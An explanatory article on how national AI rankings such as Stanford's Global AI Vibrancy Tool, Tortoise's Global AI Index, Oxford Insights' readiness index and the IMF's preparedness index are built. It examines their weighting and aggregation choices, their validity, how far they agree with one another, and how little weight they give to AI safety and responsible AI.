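# How weighting choices and safety measures affect national AI rankings

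## What is a national AI ranking and how is one calculated?

A national AI ranking lists countries in order of their strength in artificial intelligence (AI) or their readiness to use it. No single statistic measures either quality, so publishers collect dozens, on subjects such as research papers, patents, private investment, supercomputers, laws passed and internet speeds. They combine these into one score per country and sort the countries by score. Statisticians call the combined score a composite index and each statistic in it an indicator. Most publishers also group their indicators by theme into pillars, such as research or infrastructure, and score each pillar before computing the total.

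The method was used in other fields before it was applied to AI. The United Nations introduced its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, in 1990, and researchers later built similar indices of countries' technological achievement. In 2017 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed an AI index covering investment, research output and technical achievements. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira's survey of nine such projects, traces Stanford University's AI Index to that proposal. The survey separates indices of AI development, adoption and readiness from a smaller group that covers only governance, ethics and democratic values. The first group produces capacity rankings, which order countries by overall AI strength, activity or readiness.

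### The main capacity rankings

| Ranking | Publisher | Editions | Countries | Indicators | What the publisher sets out to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | Launched 2017; latest November 2025 | 36 | 23 | AI activity, development and impact within a country |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media, now under the name of The Observer | Sixth edition, 2025 | 93 | 108 | AI investment, innovation and implementation |
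| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | Eighth edition, 2025, corrected January 2026 | 195 | 69 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public |
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 2023 | 174 | 28 | Readiness to adopt AI |
| OECD.AI Index | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Introduced February 2026 | OECD members | 28 | How far countries have carried out the OECD's Recommendation on AI |

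The Stanford tool was launched in 2017 and relaunched in 2024, according to *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) set out 42 indicators in eight pillars for the relaunched version. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and announced a "streamlined indicator set", which was still current in mid-November 2026. AI Spectrum India, a news site, reports that the new set has 23 indicators in seven pillars. Another site, Aigazine, still reports 42 indicators, but 23 fits Stanford's description better.

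Tortoise Media, a British news company, created the Global AI Index, and the newspaper The Observer now publishes it. The 2025 edition covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators, according to Taiwan News and African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index*. It is the sixth edition, according to Comland's company blog post *Global AI Index 2025*. The index's implementation pillar covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment, its innovation pillar covers research and development, and its investment pillar covers the commercial ecosystem and government strategy.

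Oxford Insights is a consultancy that advises governments. In its latest report, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) mention UNESCO and the G20 among the bodies that use the index as a benchmark. The January 2026 version of the report replaces a December 2025 version that contained wrong scores and ranks, so readers who quote the report should check which version they have. The team has invited governments to send evidence for a 2026 edition, but in late October 2026 the Oxford Insights website still listed the 2025 edition as its newest.

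The OECD's is the newest of the five. OECD (2026) describes it as a tool for measuring national AI capabilities and tracking progress on the OECD's Recommendation, a set of principles for trustworthy AI. According to the paper's foreword, the 28 indicators fall under five policy areas, all of them specific to AI.

In July 2026, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China released a new Global AI Innovation Index, which it compiles with Peking University. The index scores 46 countries on 41 indicators and ranks the United States first with 78.44 points and China second with 60.49, according to 刘 (2026), *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. In September, WITSA (2026), a technology industry alliance, published an index that covers 105 economies and uses 83 indicators. It shares the name Global AI Index with Tortoise's ranking but is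 unrelated to it.

The number of indicators is only a rough guide to how detailed a ranking is. Fattorini and colleagues point out that some publishers count a per-person version of a statistic as a separate indicator and others do not. Their comparison table lists 29 indicators for the IMF index, while Puerta Pereira counts 28.

### From raw statistics to a score

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, is the standard guide to building a composite index. Six of its ten steps bear directly on the score: defining the concept, choosing indicators, filling gaps in the data, normalising, weighting and aggregating (which the Handbook treats as a single step), and testing how robust the result is. The other four are examining correlations among the indicators, returning to the underlying data to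 explain the results, comparing the index with other measures, and presenting it.

A national AI ranking starts with a definition of what it measures, which determines which statistics are relevant. Fattorini and colleagues define AI vibrancy as the "level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country". In 2024 they divided it into research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. Changing the definition can change the structure of an index. Until 2024, Oxford Insights assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services, using three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. For 2025, Iida and colleagues adopted a broader question, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?", and moved to six pillars. One of these,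 resilience, covers managing social, economic and environmental strains from AI and preparing for new risks to national security. For several of these indices, it is doubtful whether the indicators capture the concept.

Available data limit which indicators a ranking can include. The Stanford team looked for data that were relevant, significant, accurate, traceable from year to year and available for many countries. They wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. They also ruled out opinion surveys because pollsters changed the questions and did not always repeat the surveys every year, so the public opinion pillar uses the volume and tone of social media posts.

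Requiring statistics about AI itself limits how many countries a ranking can cover. Stanford's index covers 36 countries. The IMF's covers 174, largely with general measures such as internet subscriptions, years of schooling, tariff rates and government effectiveness, which statistical agencies and international bodies already collect almost everywhere. An index meant to cover the whole world will usually measure general development along with AI.

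When a country has no figure for an indicator in a given year, the Stanford method inserts the median, the middle value among all the countries. When no country has a figure, the method drops the indicator for that year and distributes its weight proportionally among the others. The median is a cautious guess, but it gives too high a score to a country that trails far behind and too low a score to a leading country that does not publish its numbers.

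Normalisation puts the indicators on a common scale, since nobody can add dollars to patents. Stanford uses the min-max method, which places each country between the lowest and the highest value that any country in the sample records:

normalised score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The top country on an indicator gets 100 and the bottom one gets 0. In 2023, according to Stanford HAI, the United States produced 61 notable machine learning models, more than any other country, and China produced 15. If the lowest country produced none, the United States scores 100 and China scores 100 × 15 ÷ 61, or 24.6. Private AI investment was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, so China scores 11.6 on that indicator if the minimum is again zero.

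Scores of this kind are relative. If the United States had produced 100 models and China the same 15, China's score would have been 15. The Handbook describes other methods, such as replacing each value with the country's rank or with the value's distance from the average in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the values spread).

Next the builder gives each indicator and pillar a weight, which determines how much it counts. At Stanford, four senior members of the AI Index team separately chose weights between 0 and 10, and the tool uses the median. Only the proportions matter, so three pillars with weights of 10, 5 and 5 make up 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the total. The team thought education and responsible AI were relatively important, but lowered their weights because the data covered some countries better than others. A low weight in this index can therefore reflect poor data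 as well as a judgement about importance.

Expert judgement is one of several ways to set the weights in an index. Principal component analysis derives them from how the indicators vary together across countries, though Fattorini and colleagues note that the results can be hard to interpret. Builders can also use regression if they have a theory of what the index should predict. Many builders weight everything equally, which looks neutral but often is not.

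Equal weights at each level of a ranking can still give individual indicators very different shares of the total score. According to Puerta Pereira, Oxford Insights' 2024 edition weighted its three pillars equally, the dimensions within each pillar equally, and the indicators within each dimension equally. The government pillar had four dimensions. One contained a single indicator, the existence of a national AI strategy, which therefore carried 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3 per cent, of the total score. Data protection law shared its dimension with four other indicators, so it carried 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 1.7 per cent, a fifth as much as the strategy.

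Aggregation is the arithmetic that turns the weighted scores into a total. Stanford, Tortoise and the IMF all add up weighted scores, and so did Oxford Insights in 2024. With weights w that sum to 1 and pillar scores s, the weighted average, or arithmetic mean, is:

total = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Stanford applies the formula twice, first to combine indicators into pillars and then to combine pillars into the total. The IMF takes the simple average of four dimensions and reports it on a scale from 0 to 1. Tortoise uses more layers, combining indicators into categories, categories into sub-pillars, and sub-pillars into the total.

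The last step is to test the result. Another competent builder might have made a different choice at each stage above, so the Handbook recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing the ranking under other reasonable choices to see how much it changes. If a country stays third under most of them, its third place is well supported. Stanford's users can do part of this themselves, with sliders that set any weight from 0 to 10 and a switch between absolute and per-person figures. Fattorini and colleagues suggest that a similar option for the treatment of missing data could be added later.

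### Compensation, and an example with three countries

When a ranking adds up weighted scores, a high score on one pillar makes up for a low score on another, which the literature on composite indices calls compensation. The weights determine how many points on one pillar offset a loss on another. If research carries 40 per cent of the total and governance 10 per cent, one extra point on research cancels a loss of four points on governance, whether governance falls from 90 to 86 or from 4 to 0. This is reasonable for some pillars, since a country with few patents may well make up for them with a lively software industry. It is harder to accept when a pillar represents something a country cannot do without.

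A builder who wants to limit compensation can take the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight:

total = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

With two equally weighted pillars, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their scores. The lower a country's score on one pillar, the more a point there is worth, and the more points it needs on the other to make up for each point lost on the first. The United Nations switched the Human Development Index from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010, partly for this reason.

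Under a geometric mean, a zero on any pillar makes the total zero, whatever the other scores. Min-max scaling gives the lowest-scoring country on each indicator a zero, and a whole pillar can also score zero. In the Oxford Insights table for 2025, for example, Bolivia has 0 for policy capacity but 44.98 for public sector adoption. Rankings that use the geometric mean therefore usually start the scale a little above zero.

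An example with three invented countries shows how these choices affect a ranking. Each country has a score for AI capacity and a score for safety, which measures its means of finding, preventing and responding to harm from AI.

| Country | Capacity | Safety | Weighted average, 80% capacity and 20% safety | Average with equal weights | Geometric mean with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
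| A | 90 | 30 | 78 | 60 | 52.0 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 62 | 65 | 64.8 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 67 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

With weights of 80 per cent on capacity and 20 per cent on safety, A comes first, C second and B last. A's 30-point lead over B on capacity is worth 24 points in the total, while B's 40-point lead on safety is worth only 8. Under equal weights, the same leads are worth 15 and 20 points. The change in weights reverses the order to B, C, A, although the countries' scores are the same.

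The geometric mean with equal weights keeps the order B, C, A but spreads the countries out. B only drops from 65 to 64.8 because its two scores are close together. A falls from 60 to 52.0, and its distance from C grows from 2.5 points to 10. The geometric mean also makes it harder for A to compensate for its low safety score with high capacity. If A's safety score stayed at 30, it could match B's equal-weight average by raising its capacity score from 90 to 100. To match B's geometric mean, it would need a capacity score of 140, on a scale that stops at 100.

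## What do these rankings claim to measure, and do they measure it?

Publishers give the quality they rank different names. Stanford calls it AI vibrancy, Oxford Insights calls it readiness and the IMF calls it preparedness. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) uses the term AI capacity for what Tortoise's index measures. Readers easily treat these words as synonyms. For example, the Free Press Journal reported India's third place for vibrancy as third place for competitiveness in *India Ranks 3rd Globally In AI Competitiveness, Surpassing Major Economies*.

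The rankings' definitions vary in how much they specify. Stanford's covers activity, development and impact. Until 2024, Oxford Insights asked a fairly narrow question about public services. Tortoise describes its subject only by listing the index's three pillars. The comparison table by Fattorini and colleagues describes preparedness in the IMF's index as "Readiness across strategic areas for AI adoption".

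Levy Yeyati distinguishes more sharply between readiness, the capacity to adopt AI today, and preparedness, the capacity to adapt to the changes AI brings, for instance by retraining people who lose their jobs. A country with fast networks and digitally skilled officials but rigid labour markets would be ready but unprepared. He reads the IMF's index as a measure of preparedness in this sense, but its indicators only partly fit that reading. Five cover wages, job mobility, retraining and social protection, while eleven cover internet access, e-commerce and online services.

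A score has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named after. The term comes from psychology, where researchers study traits such as intelligence and anxiety that they cannot measure directly. Researchers cannot measure a country's vibrancy directly either, so they test vibrancy scores indirectly. They ask whether the indicators cover the whole concept, whether the score agrees with other measures of the same concept, and whether it differs from measures of something simpler, such as national income.

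### Coverage and the "mashup" criticism

Stanford's tool does not fully cover its own definition of vibrancy, which includes impact as one of three parts. None of the 42 indicators in the 2024 edition measures how many firms use AI or what they gain from it. The economy pillar counts investment, new companies, hiring and skills, all of which come before any impact. The team knew of the gap but lacked usable surveys of business use.

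A different problem with the IMF's index is its reliance on general measures. In Puerta Pereira's list of indicators, only one, on frontier technology, includes AI research, while others cover things like fixed telephone lines and postal reliability. General digital capability may belong in any measure of readiness, since a government that cannot run a website is unlikely to run an AI system well. But the same indicators could be used, with little change, in an index of readiness for e-commerce.

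The economist Martin Ravallion, who directed research at the World Bank, named this kind of index in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2010). The builder of a mashup index chooses both the ingredients and the weights, limited mainly by which data exist. Some other composite measures have a theory that determines both. Gross domestic product, for instance, adds up goods and services at their market prices. Ravallion argued that users of a mashup index cannot tell what the total means, or how much gain on one ingredient is supposed to make up for a loss on another. He asked builders to say more clearly what they were measuring, state the trade-offs and test how far the results depended on their choices.

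AI rankings combine indicators such as patents and supercomputers, but no accepted theory establishes how much one is worth relative to the other. Vanessa Parli, director of research at Stanford HAI, says users can change the weights in Stanford's tool because people hold different views of what defines a country's AI standing. This lets users decide how much each indicator counts, but not which indicators are included. A user who thinks business use of AI matters most, for example, cannot add it to the score by changing the weights.

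Fattorini and colleagues also respond to the criticism that their index includes thin data. They kept the responsible AI pillar, despite its few indicators, partly to encourage other researchers to produce better ones. They are candid about this, but it means the published ranking partly reflects what they hope to measure later.

Some AI rankings use other indices as components. Dubey and Chakraborty, of India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, track the diffusion of AI by averaging AI patents per million people, venture capital in AI as a share of GDP, and the IMF's preparedness score. They report that deriving the weights statistically gives a ranking that correlates above 0.99 with the simple average. The order is therefore very stable, but that doesn't show that the index measures diffusion. Patents and venture capital describe the supply of AI, and the IMF's score describes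 general conditions for adopting it, so the index contains no data on whether anyone uses AI. They suggest adding adoption data in future.

### Do the rankings agree with one another?

If rankings measured the same quality, their scores would rise and fall together. Levy Yeyati tested this with five indices: Tortoise's, Stanford's, Oxford Insights', the IMF's and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital development in general. The average correlation between pairs of indices was 0.47, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. It fell to 0.33 when he added two indices of AI governance.

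The average is less useful than the pattern behind it, which is that capacity rankings seem to fall into two families. Tortoise and Stanford, which correlate at 0.88, mostly measure how much AI research and business a country has. Oxford Insights and the IMF, which correlate at 0.93, mostly measure how well a country's institutions and networks work. Correlations between the two families are much weaker. The IMF's and Stanford's scores, for example, correlate at only 0.32, so one explains about a tenth of the variation in the other.

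Even the agreement inside a family may be weaker than it looks. Levy Yeyati correlates raw scores. In his data, the United States scores 100 in Tortoise's index and 75 in Stanford's, China scores 54 and 35, and the United Kingdom and India score 30 or less in both. Two countries far ahead of the rest in both indices can produce a high correlation even if the indices order the other countries differently. The comparison also mixes editions from 2023 to 2025 and indices that cover from 36 to 191 countries. It contains at least one clear error, a table that ranks the United States 17th in Stanford's index but gives it the highest score in the row.

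Rankings of a broad concept can reasonably differ, so comparing the indices' sub-scores is a fairer test, but those results are also mixed. Six of the indices have a score for innovation or research, and these scores correlate at 0.58 on average, ranging from 0.02 between Stanford and the IMF to 0.86 between Tortoise and Stanford. Scores for education and skills agree less. Stanford's education pillar correlates at 0.38 with Tortoise's talent score, 0.28 with Oxford Insights' human capital score and 0.02 with the IMF's. At least one of these four scores does not measure a country's supply of skilled people.

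### Are they more than a measure of wealth?

A ranking that only reproduced the order of countries by income would add nothing. Levy Yeyati regressed each index on income per head and a marker for Latin America. Together, these explain 43 per cent of the variation in the IMF's scores, 39 per cent in Oxford Insights', 18 per cent in Tortoise's and 3 per cent in Stanford's. He concludes that high income is not a precondition for AI readiness. His figures support the weaker claim that none of these indices simply reproduces income, but they also show that richer countries score reliably higher on all of them except Stanford's.

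Stanford's 3 per cent is less impressive than it appears, because its default ranking uses many national totals, which depend more on a country's size than on its people's wealth. India, a lower-middle-income country with an enormous population, does well on them. Such a ranking should be compared with the size of the economy, which Levy Yeyati's regressions do not include. Income per head also varies less among Stanford's 36 countries than among the IMF's 174, which limits how much of the ranking it can explain.

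The overlap with general digital development is clearer. Oxford Insights' infrastructure score correlates at 0.92 with the IMF's digital infrastructure score, and the OECD toolkit's measure of internet access correlates at 0.82 with Oxford Insights' score and 0.84 with the IMF's. On infrastructure, the AI readiness rankings largely repeat an ordinary digital index. Titles are starting to combine the two subjects as well. IMD, a Swiss business school, used to publish a ranking of digital competitiveness and now publishes the *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026).

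### Papers, profiles and degree courses

Many indicators are proxies, meaning statistics that stand in for something harder to observe. In 2023 researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, criticised several that were then common. They objected that Oxford Insights' index used only ten indicators with equal weights, so that having an AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use, and that seven of the ten came from other indices. The index now has many more indicators, so that complaint no longer applies, but some of their other objections still do. A count of "AI players" gives a leading research university the same weight as a tiny start-up, and a figure for public investment doesn't show how well the government spent the money.

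Counts of research papers are the most common proxy for research strength, but they favour large countries and are a poor guide to quality. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US* reports that China led the world in AI papers, citations and patents in Stanford's data for 2024. Yet Li Xiuquan of the Chinese institute behind the Global AI Innovation Index, whom 刘 quotes, says that China still has fewer highly cited papers at the top AI conferences than the United States. Both statements can be true, so an index builder's choice between the two measures does much to determine which country leads. Chatham House adds that citation databases can under-represent researchers in poorer countries.

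Many rankings use LinkedIn data to measure talent. Stanford's 2024 edition took five indicators from the site, covering hiring, skills, the concentration of AI workers, their migration and their gender balance. Chatham House counted more than a dozen LinkedIn indicators in Tortoise's index. People write their own profiles, and some exaggerate. More importantly, the share of workers who use LinkedIn differs between countries, so a low score may only mean that few of a country's engineers use it.

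Such indicators can give a small country almost the same score as a much larger one. In Stanford's separate Economic Competitiveness score for 2023, China had 27.09 points and Luxembourg 26.25. Fattorini and colleagues explain that Luxembourg was among the top three countries for AI hiring, concentration of talent and net migration of AI skills. All three are LinkedIn rates, which do not depend on the number of people involved. It is hard to believe that Luxembourg's AI economy was nearly as competitive as China's in any sense that a minister or investor would recognise.

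Stanford's education pillar had the weakest proxy. Its two indicators were the number of AI degree programmes taught in English and their share of all AI degree programmes, both from the course-listing site Studyportals. The United Kingdom led on the number of programmes. A country gains nothing on these indicators by training thousands of AI engineers in Korean, Portuguese or Chinese, which probably explains much of the pillar's near-zero correlation with the IMF's human capital score. The Stanford team had first tried to get graduate numbers from national statistical offices, but some sent incomplete figures and others did not reply. For 2025 the team merged education into a new talent pillar, according to AI Spectrum India.

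### Do the rankings undervalue Latin America?

These biases should lower the scores of some regions, and Levy Yeyati argues that Latin America is one of them. He points out that Uruguay has excellent digital public services, that Chile adopted an AI strategy early and built ethics and education into it, and that Brazil has issued guidelines on transparency and rights in AI. Indices based largely on patents, papers and start-ups capture little of this, and much of the evidence is in Spanish or Portuguese. He makes a similar argument about informal innovation elsewhere, citing Kenya's mobile money among other examples, but that is a payment system and would not obviously belong in an AI index.

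In his regressions, Latin American countries score about 9 points lower on Oxford Insights' index than other countries with the same income per head, and 6 points lower on the IMF's. On Tortoise's and Stanford's indices, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The indices may miss what the region does well, or the region may be behind, and his regressions don't show which explanation is right.

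One of Levy Yeyati's own results counts against the first explanation, that a bias towards patents and start-ups causes the gap. The Global Index on Responsible AI concentrates on human rights and governance, areas in which he says Brazil and Chile go unrewarded, and it draws on a large international network of researchers. If the explanation were right, the gap should shrink on this index, but it grows to almost 13 points. He also thinks that the AGILE Index, a ranking of AI governance, presents Latin America more favourably, but his averages of 58 for the region and 77 for the rest are further apart than on any other index he compares.

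His data also need some caution. Notes to one chart list 306 countries outside Latin America for the Oxford Insights index, which he says covers only 183 countries. If the regressions use the same file, they count many countries twice and overstate the certainty of the results. He also writes that Stanford covers no Latin American country, but the Free Press Journal mentions Brazil in its report on the 2025 edition. He accepts that measurement problems may exaggerate the region's weaknesses, but he maintains that the region is falling behind. The claim of undervaluation is plausible for some countries, especially Uruguay, but unproven for the region as a whole.

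### The same country in different rankings

The differences in concept become concrete when one country appears in several lists.

| Country | Tortoise, 2024 | Stanford, data for 2023 | Stanford, data for 2024 | Oxford Insights, before the 2025 redesign | IMF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
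| India | 10 | 4 | 3 | 45 | 65 |
| Canada | 5 (2023 edition) | 14 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| Estonia | 32 | 32 | not in the top ten | 21 | 5 |

Most of these ranks come from Levy Yeyati, and Canada's come partly from a Federal Reserve note (2025) that compares several indices. India has the widest spread, 61 places between Stanford and the IMF. It has a great deal of AI activity, but its schooling, internet access and public administration are uneven across a very large population. Both ranks can be right, because Stanford's describes the activity and the IMF's describes average conditions. Estonia, by contrast, is a small state with excellent digital government and few AI companies. It ranks 32nd in both Tortoise and Stanford, but the Tortoise rank is the stronger result because that edition covered 83 countries and Stanford covered 36.

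The 2023 rankings show the same split. Tortoise ranked Singapore third and Canada fifth that year, and India was outside its top ten. Stanford, using 2023 data, ranked India fourth, the United Arab Emirates fifth and Singapore tenth. Tortoise combines absolute measures with measures relative to a country's size, which helps small, dense AI hubs. Stanford's default ranking gives more weight to total volume. India came first for citations of conference papers, second for AI projects on the software-sharing site GitHub and second for its share of social media conversation about AI. When Stanford recalculates per head, Singapore moves from tenth to second.

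According to Fattorini and colleagues, the Emirates came fifth because they were among the top three for two kinds of AI investment, minority stakes and public offerings, and scored well on AI talent migration and internet speed. Large deals in one year may not be repeated the next, and the Emirates were eighth in the 2025 edition.

Canada's fall from fifth to 14th reflects the crowding of countries' scores more than Canada's own performance. It had 15.71 points in Stanford's ranking for 2023, against 18.15 for Singapore in tenth place. In the 2025 edition, Canada rose to tenth with a slightly lower score of 15.56. In Aigazine's list, the seven countries from South Korea in fourth place to Canada in tenth are within 1.7 points of one another. Spain is seventh, 0.06 points behind Singapore, and Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) cites that place as international recognition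 of a solid and advanced AI ecosystem. Spain's score supports little more than the claim that it is in a large group behind the top three.

India ranks third in the same edition with 21.59 points, and its margin over the countries below is wider. Outlook Business describes this as a jump from seventh. Stanford's 2024 edition put India fourth for the earlier year, so some of the jump probably comes from the new set of indicators. Stanford plans another update by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

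All these AI activity rankings put the United States first and China second, but they disagree about the size of the gap. Stanford's 2025 edition gives the United States 78.60 points and China 36.95, a gap of about 42, up from 30 in the previous edition. The Chinese Global AI Innovation Index has a gap of 17.95 points, which 刘 reports has narrowed every year since 2023, when it was 22.02. Part of the difference comes from what each team counts. The Chinese index includes data centres and patents per head, two of the indicators on which China gained more than ten points on the United States. Stanford acknowledges that its data may not capture the full scale of China's AI sector. Its two editions are also hard to compare because its indicators changed, so the widening gap in its scores is weak evidence that China is falling further behind.

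## Do the leading rankings reward deployment more than safety?

Capacity rankings could encourage governments to put AI into use faster than they can make it safe. That worry combines scale, deployment and speed, which an index can measure separately. Scale is the volume of a country's AI research, investment and computing power. Deployment is how widely its firms, public bodies and citizens use AI. Speed is how fast either grows. A country can have one without the others. For example, a small state might use AI in every ministry without training a model.

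Safety capacity includes bodies that test AI systems, legal powers to act on what they find, safety research, and systems for reporting incidents. An index that measures safety by counting papers covers only the research.

| Index | Scale | Deployment | Safety capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2024 edition | About 57 of 100 points | No direct measure | Research papers on responsible AI, worth up to 5.7 points, and a count of AI laws of every kind |
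| Global AI Innovation Index (China), 2026 | Most of the indicators its publisher highlights | One of five dimensions covers industry and applications | No dimension of its own |
| Tortoise, 2025 | Research, development, investment and infrastructure | Mainly the conditions for using AI | No sub-pillar of its own |
| IMF, 2023 | Very little | General conditions for adopting AI | Nothing specific to AI |
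| Oxford Insights, 2025 | Parts of two pillars | Most of one pillar and part of another | Parts of two pillars |

Most of these indices contain little about deployment or safety. Stanford's is the easiest to check, because its publisher releases every weight.

### What Stanford's weights reward

Fattorini and colleagues give the default weights for the 2024 edition, with a reason for nearly every one.

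| Pillar | Weight (0 to 10) | Share of total | Stated reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.57% | None given |
| Economy | 8 | 22.86% | Needs more indicators of AI adoption |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.14% | Lacks data on, for example, data centres |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.43% | Lacks measures such as government budgets for AI |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.71% | May overlap with research and development |
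| Education | 2 | 5.71% | Favours courses taught in English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.71% | Less relevant than pillars such as policy |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.86% | Few indicators and poor coverage |

Every indicator runs from 0 to 100, so its share of the total weight is also the most points it can add to a country's score. That share is the pillar weight multiplied by the indicator weight. Papers, citations, patents, models and software projects account for 28.6 points, AI investment and newly funded companies for 15.2, and supercomputers and semiconductor exports for 13.4. A country can therefore earn about 57 of its 100 points from the volume of its research, investment and hardware.

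Data availability explains much of this. The team lowered six of the eight pillar weights because of gaps, biases or overlaps in the data, and only research and development kept the full weight of 10. Databases of papers, patents and private investment cover between 94 and 100 per cent of Stanford's 36 countries, so lowering weights for poor data favours indicators of scale. But the team did not apply this rule evenly. The two supercomputer indicators covered 75 per cent of countries in 2023 and received indicator weights of 9 and 10, while four LinkedIn indicators covered 67 to 69 per cent and received weights of 6 or less.

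Deployment counts for much less. The ranking has no indicator of business use, and the closest substitutes describe the labour market. AI hiring, AI skills and the concentration of AI workers are together worth at most 5.4 points, slightly less than the responsible AI pillar. The share of job advertisements that list AI skills has a weight of zero because the data covered only 39 per cent of countries. The number of applications built on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) is worth 1.2 points, but it reflects where the developers are based, and their customers may be in other countries.

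Better surveys would only partly fill this gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of organisations use AI and nearly 53 per cent of the population uses generative AI. When adoption is that high, asking firms whether they use AI will do little to distinguish leading countries. An index would need to measure how much firms use it and for what.

The speed of growth counts for even less. The only Stanford indicator that measures a rate of change is the yearly growth in AI hiring relative to all hiring, which is worth up to 2.2 points. The others measure a level or total for a single year. Min-max scaling also removes any growth that all countries share, so if every country doubled its papers and investment, no score on those indicators would change. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) describes India as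 overtaking advanced economies "in AI growth", but India had overtaken them in its score for a single year.

### Why responsible AI has a low weight

Stanford's responsible AI pillar consists of six counts, each the number of submissions on responsible AI from a given country to one academic conference. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI cover machine learning or AI in general, while FAccT and AIES specialise in fairness and ethics. The team's definition of responsible AI covers data governance, explainability, fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security and safety. At any one conference, a paper on explaining loan decisions counts as much as a paper on preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon.

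Fattorini and colleagues note that the pillar does not measure whether businesses put responsible AI into practice. Their explanations for its low weight are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they say that the data covered some countries better than others. In a footnote, they refer more generally to limited data and the small number of indicators. In the appendix on weights, they cite a possible overlap with the research and development pillar.

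The team's own coverage table does not support the explanation about countries. All six responsible AI indicators have data for 100 per cent of countries in every year from 2019 to 2023. The team may have meant something the table cannot show, such as these conferences attracting researchers from some countries more than others. The table would miss this because a country whose researchers submit nothing has a valid figure of zero and counts as covered.

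The overlap is the more plausible explanation, because a country with many AI researchers will usually produce many papers on responsible AI, and the research pillar already counts conference papers. The explanations may also differ because the weights are medians of four people's choices, and those people may have had different reasons.

If poor coverage were the problem, the team could raise the weight of responsible AI once it had data from more countries. If overlap is the problem, more data of the same kind would not help, and the pillar needs indicators that do not depend on the size of a country's research community. Fattorini and colleagues invite users to change any weight, but raising this one only gives more points to countries that submit many conference papers.

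Data on how responsibly companies build AI are scarce. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the same annual report, developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, and no standardised data exist for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time. A single score for responsible AI would also hide trade-offs that the chapter describes, such as gains in privacy that reduce fairness.

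That shortage does not explain why the index omits public institutions. Stanford's team already used web searches to record whether each country has a national AI strategy. It could have checked in the same way whether a country has a public body that tests AI models or a system for reporting AI incidents.

### Policy, laws and public enthusiasm

The policy and governance pillar does little to make up for the thin responsible AI pillar. It consists of the national strategy, the number of AI-related laws passed and the number of times legislators mention AI. A law that funds AI start-ups counts the same as one that lets a regulator withdraw a dangerous product. The team calculates the index from one calendar year's data at a time, so a law seems to earn points only in the year it passes. A country that passed thorough AI laws in 2021 and none in 2023 would then get no credit for them in the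 2023 ranking.

The pillar leaves out some of the United Kingdom's work on AI safety. Fattorini and colleagues note that the country hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and was among the first to set up an AI safety institute. None of the 42 indicators records a summit or an institute. The United Kingdom did lead on mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings, so its institute could have raised its score if members of Parliament talked about it, but not by testing models.

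Safety carries little weight even on a generous reading that counts every point for policy and governance as safety capacity. The policy and governance pillar and responsible AI together make up 17.14 per cent of the total, the same share as infrastructure alone.

Public enthusiasm for AI also raises a country's score. The public opinion pillar includes the net sentiment of social media posts about AI (positive mentions minus negative ones). This is worth up to 2.2 points, almost twice as much as a country's responsible AI submissions to NeurIPS, which are worth 1.2. Moving from the lowest sentiment score to the highest would make up for a fall of 39 points out of 100 on the responsible AI pillar. It would also more than cover the 2.0-point gap between South Korea in seventh place and Japan in ninth in the 2023 ranking. People who post angrily about deepfakes or unfair automated decisions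 lower their country's score, although such complaints are one way a society finds out about harm.

Stanford also publishes three sub-indices, on innovation, on economic competitiveness, and on policy, governance and public engagement, but none of them includes the responsible AI indicators. The policy sub-index combines the policy and governance pillar with the public opinion pillar, and Fattorini and colleagues present it as a way to find the leaders in "creating an enabling policy environment for AI". For 2023, the United States ranked first with 63.14 points, followed by the United Kingdom with 60.21 and Belgium with 55.92. The sub-index measures political activity and public mood, though a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how well governments control AI.

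The responsible AI score has little effect on the top of the overall ranking. If the United States had scored zero for responsible AI in 2023, it would have lost at most 5.7 of its 70.06 points and would still have led China by 24 points. The United States submitted more responsible AI papers than any other country, so the pillar adds to the lead it already has from its research.

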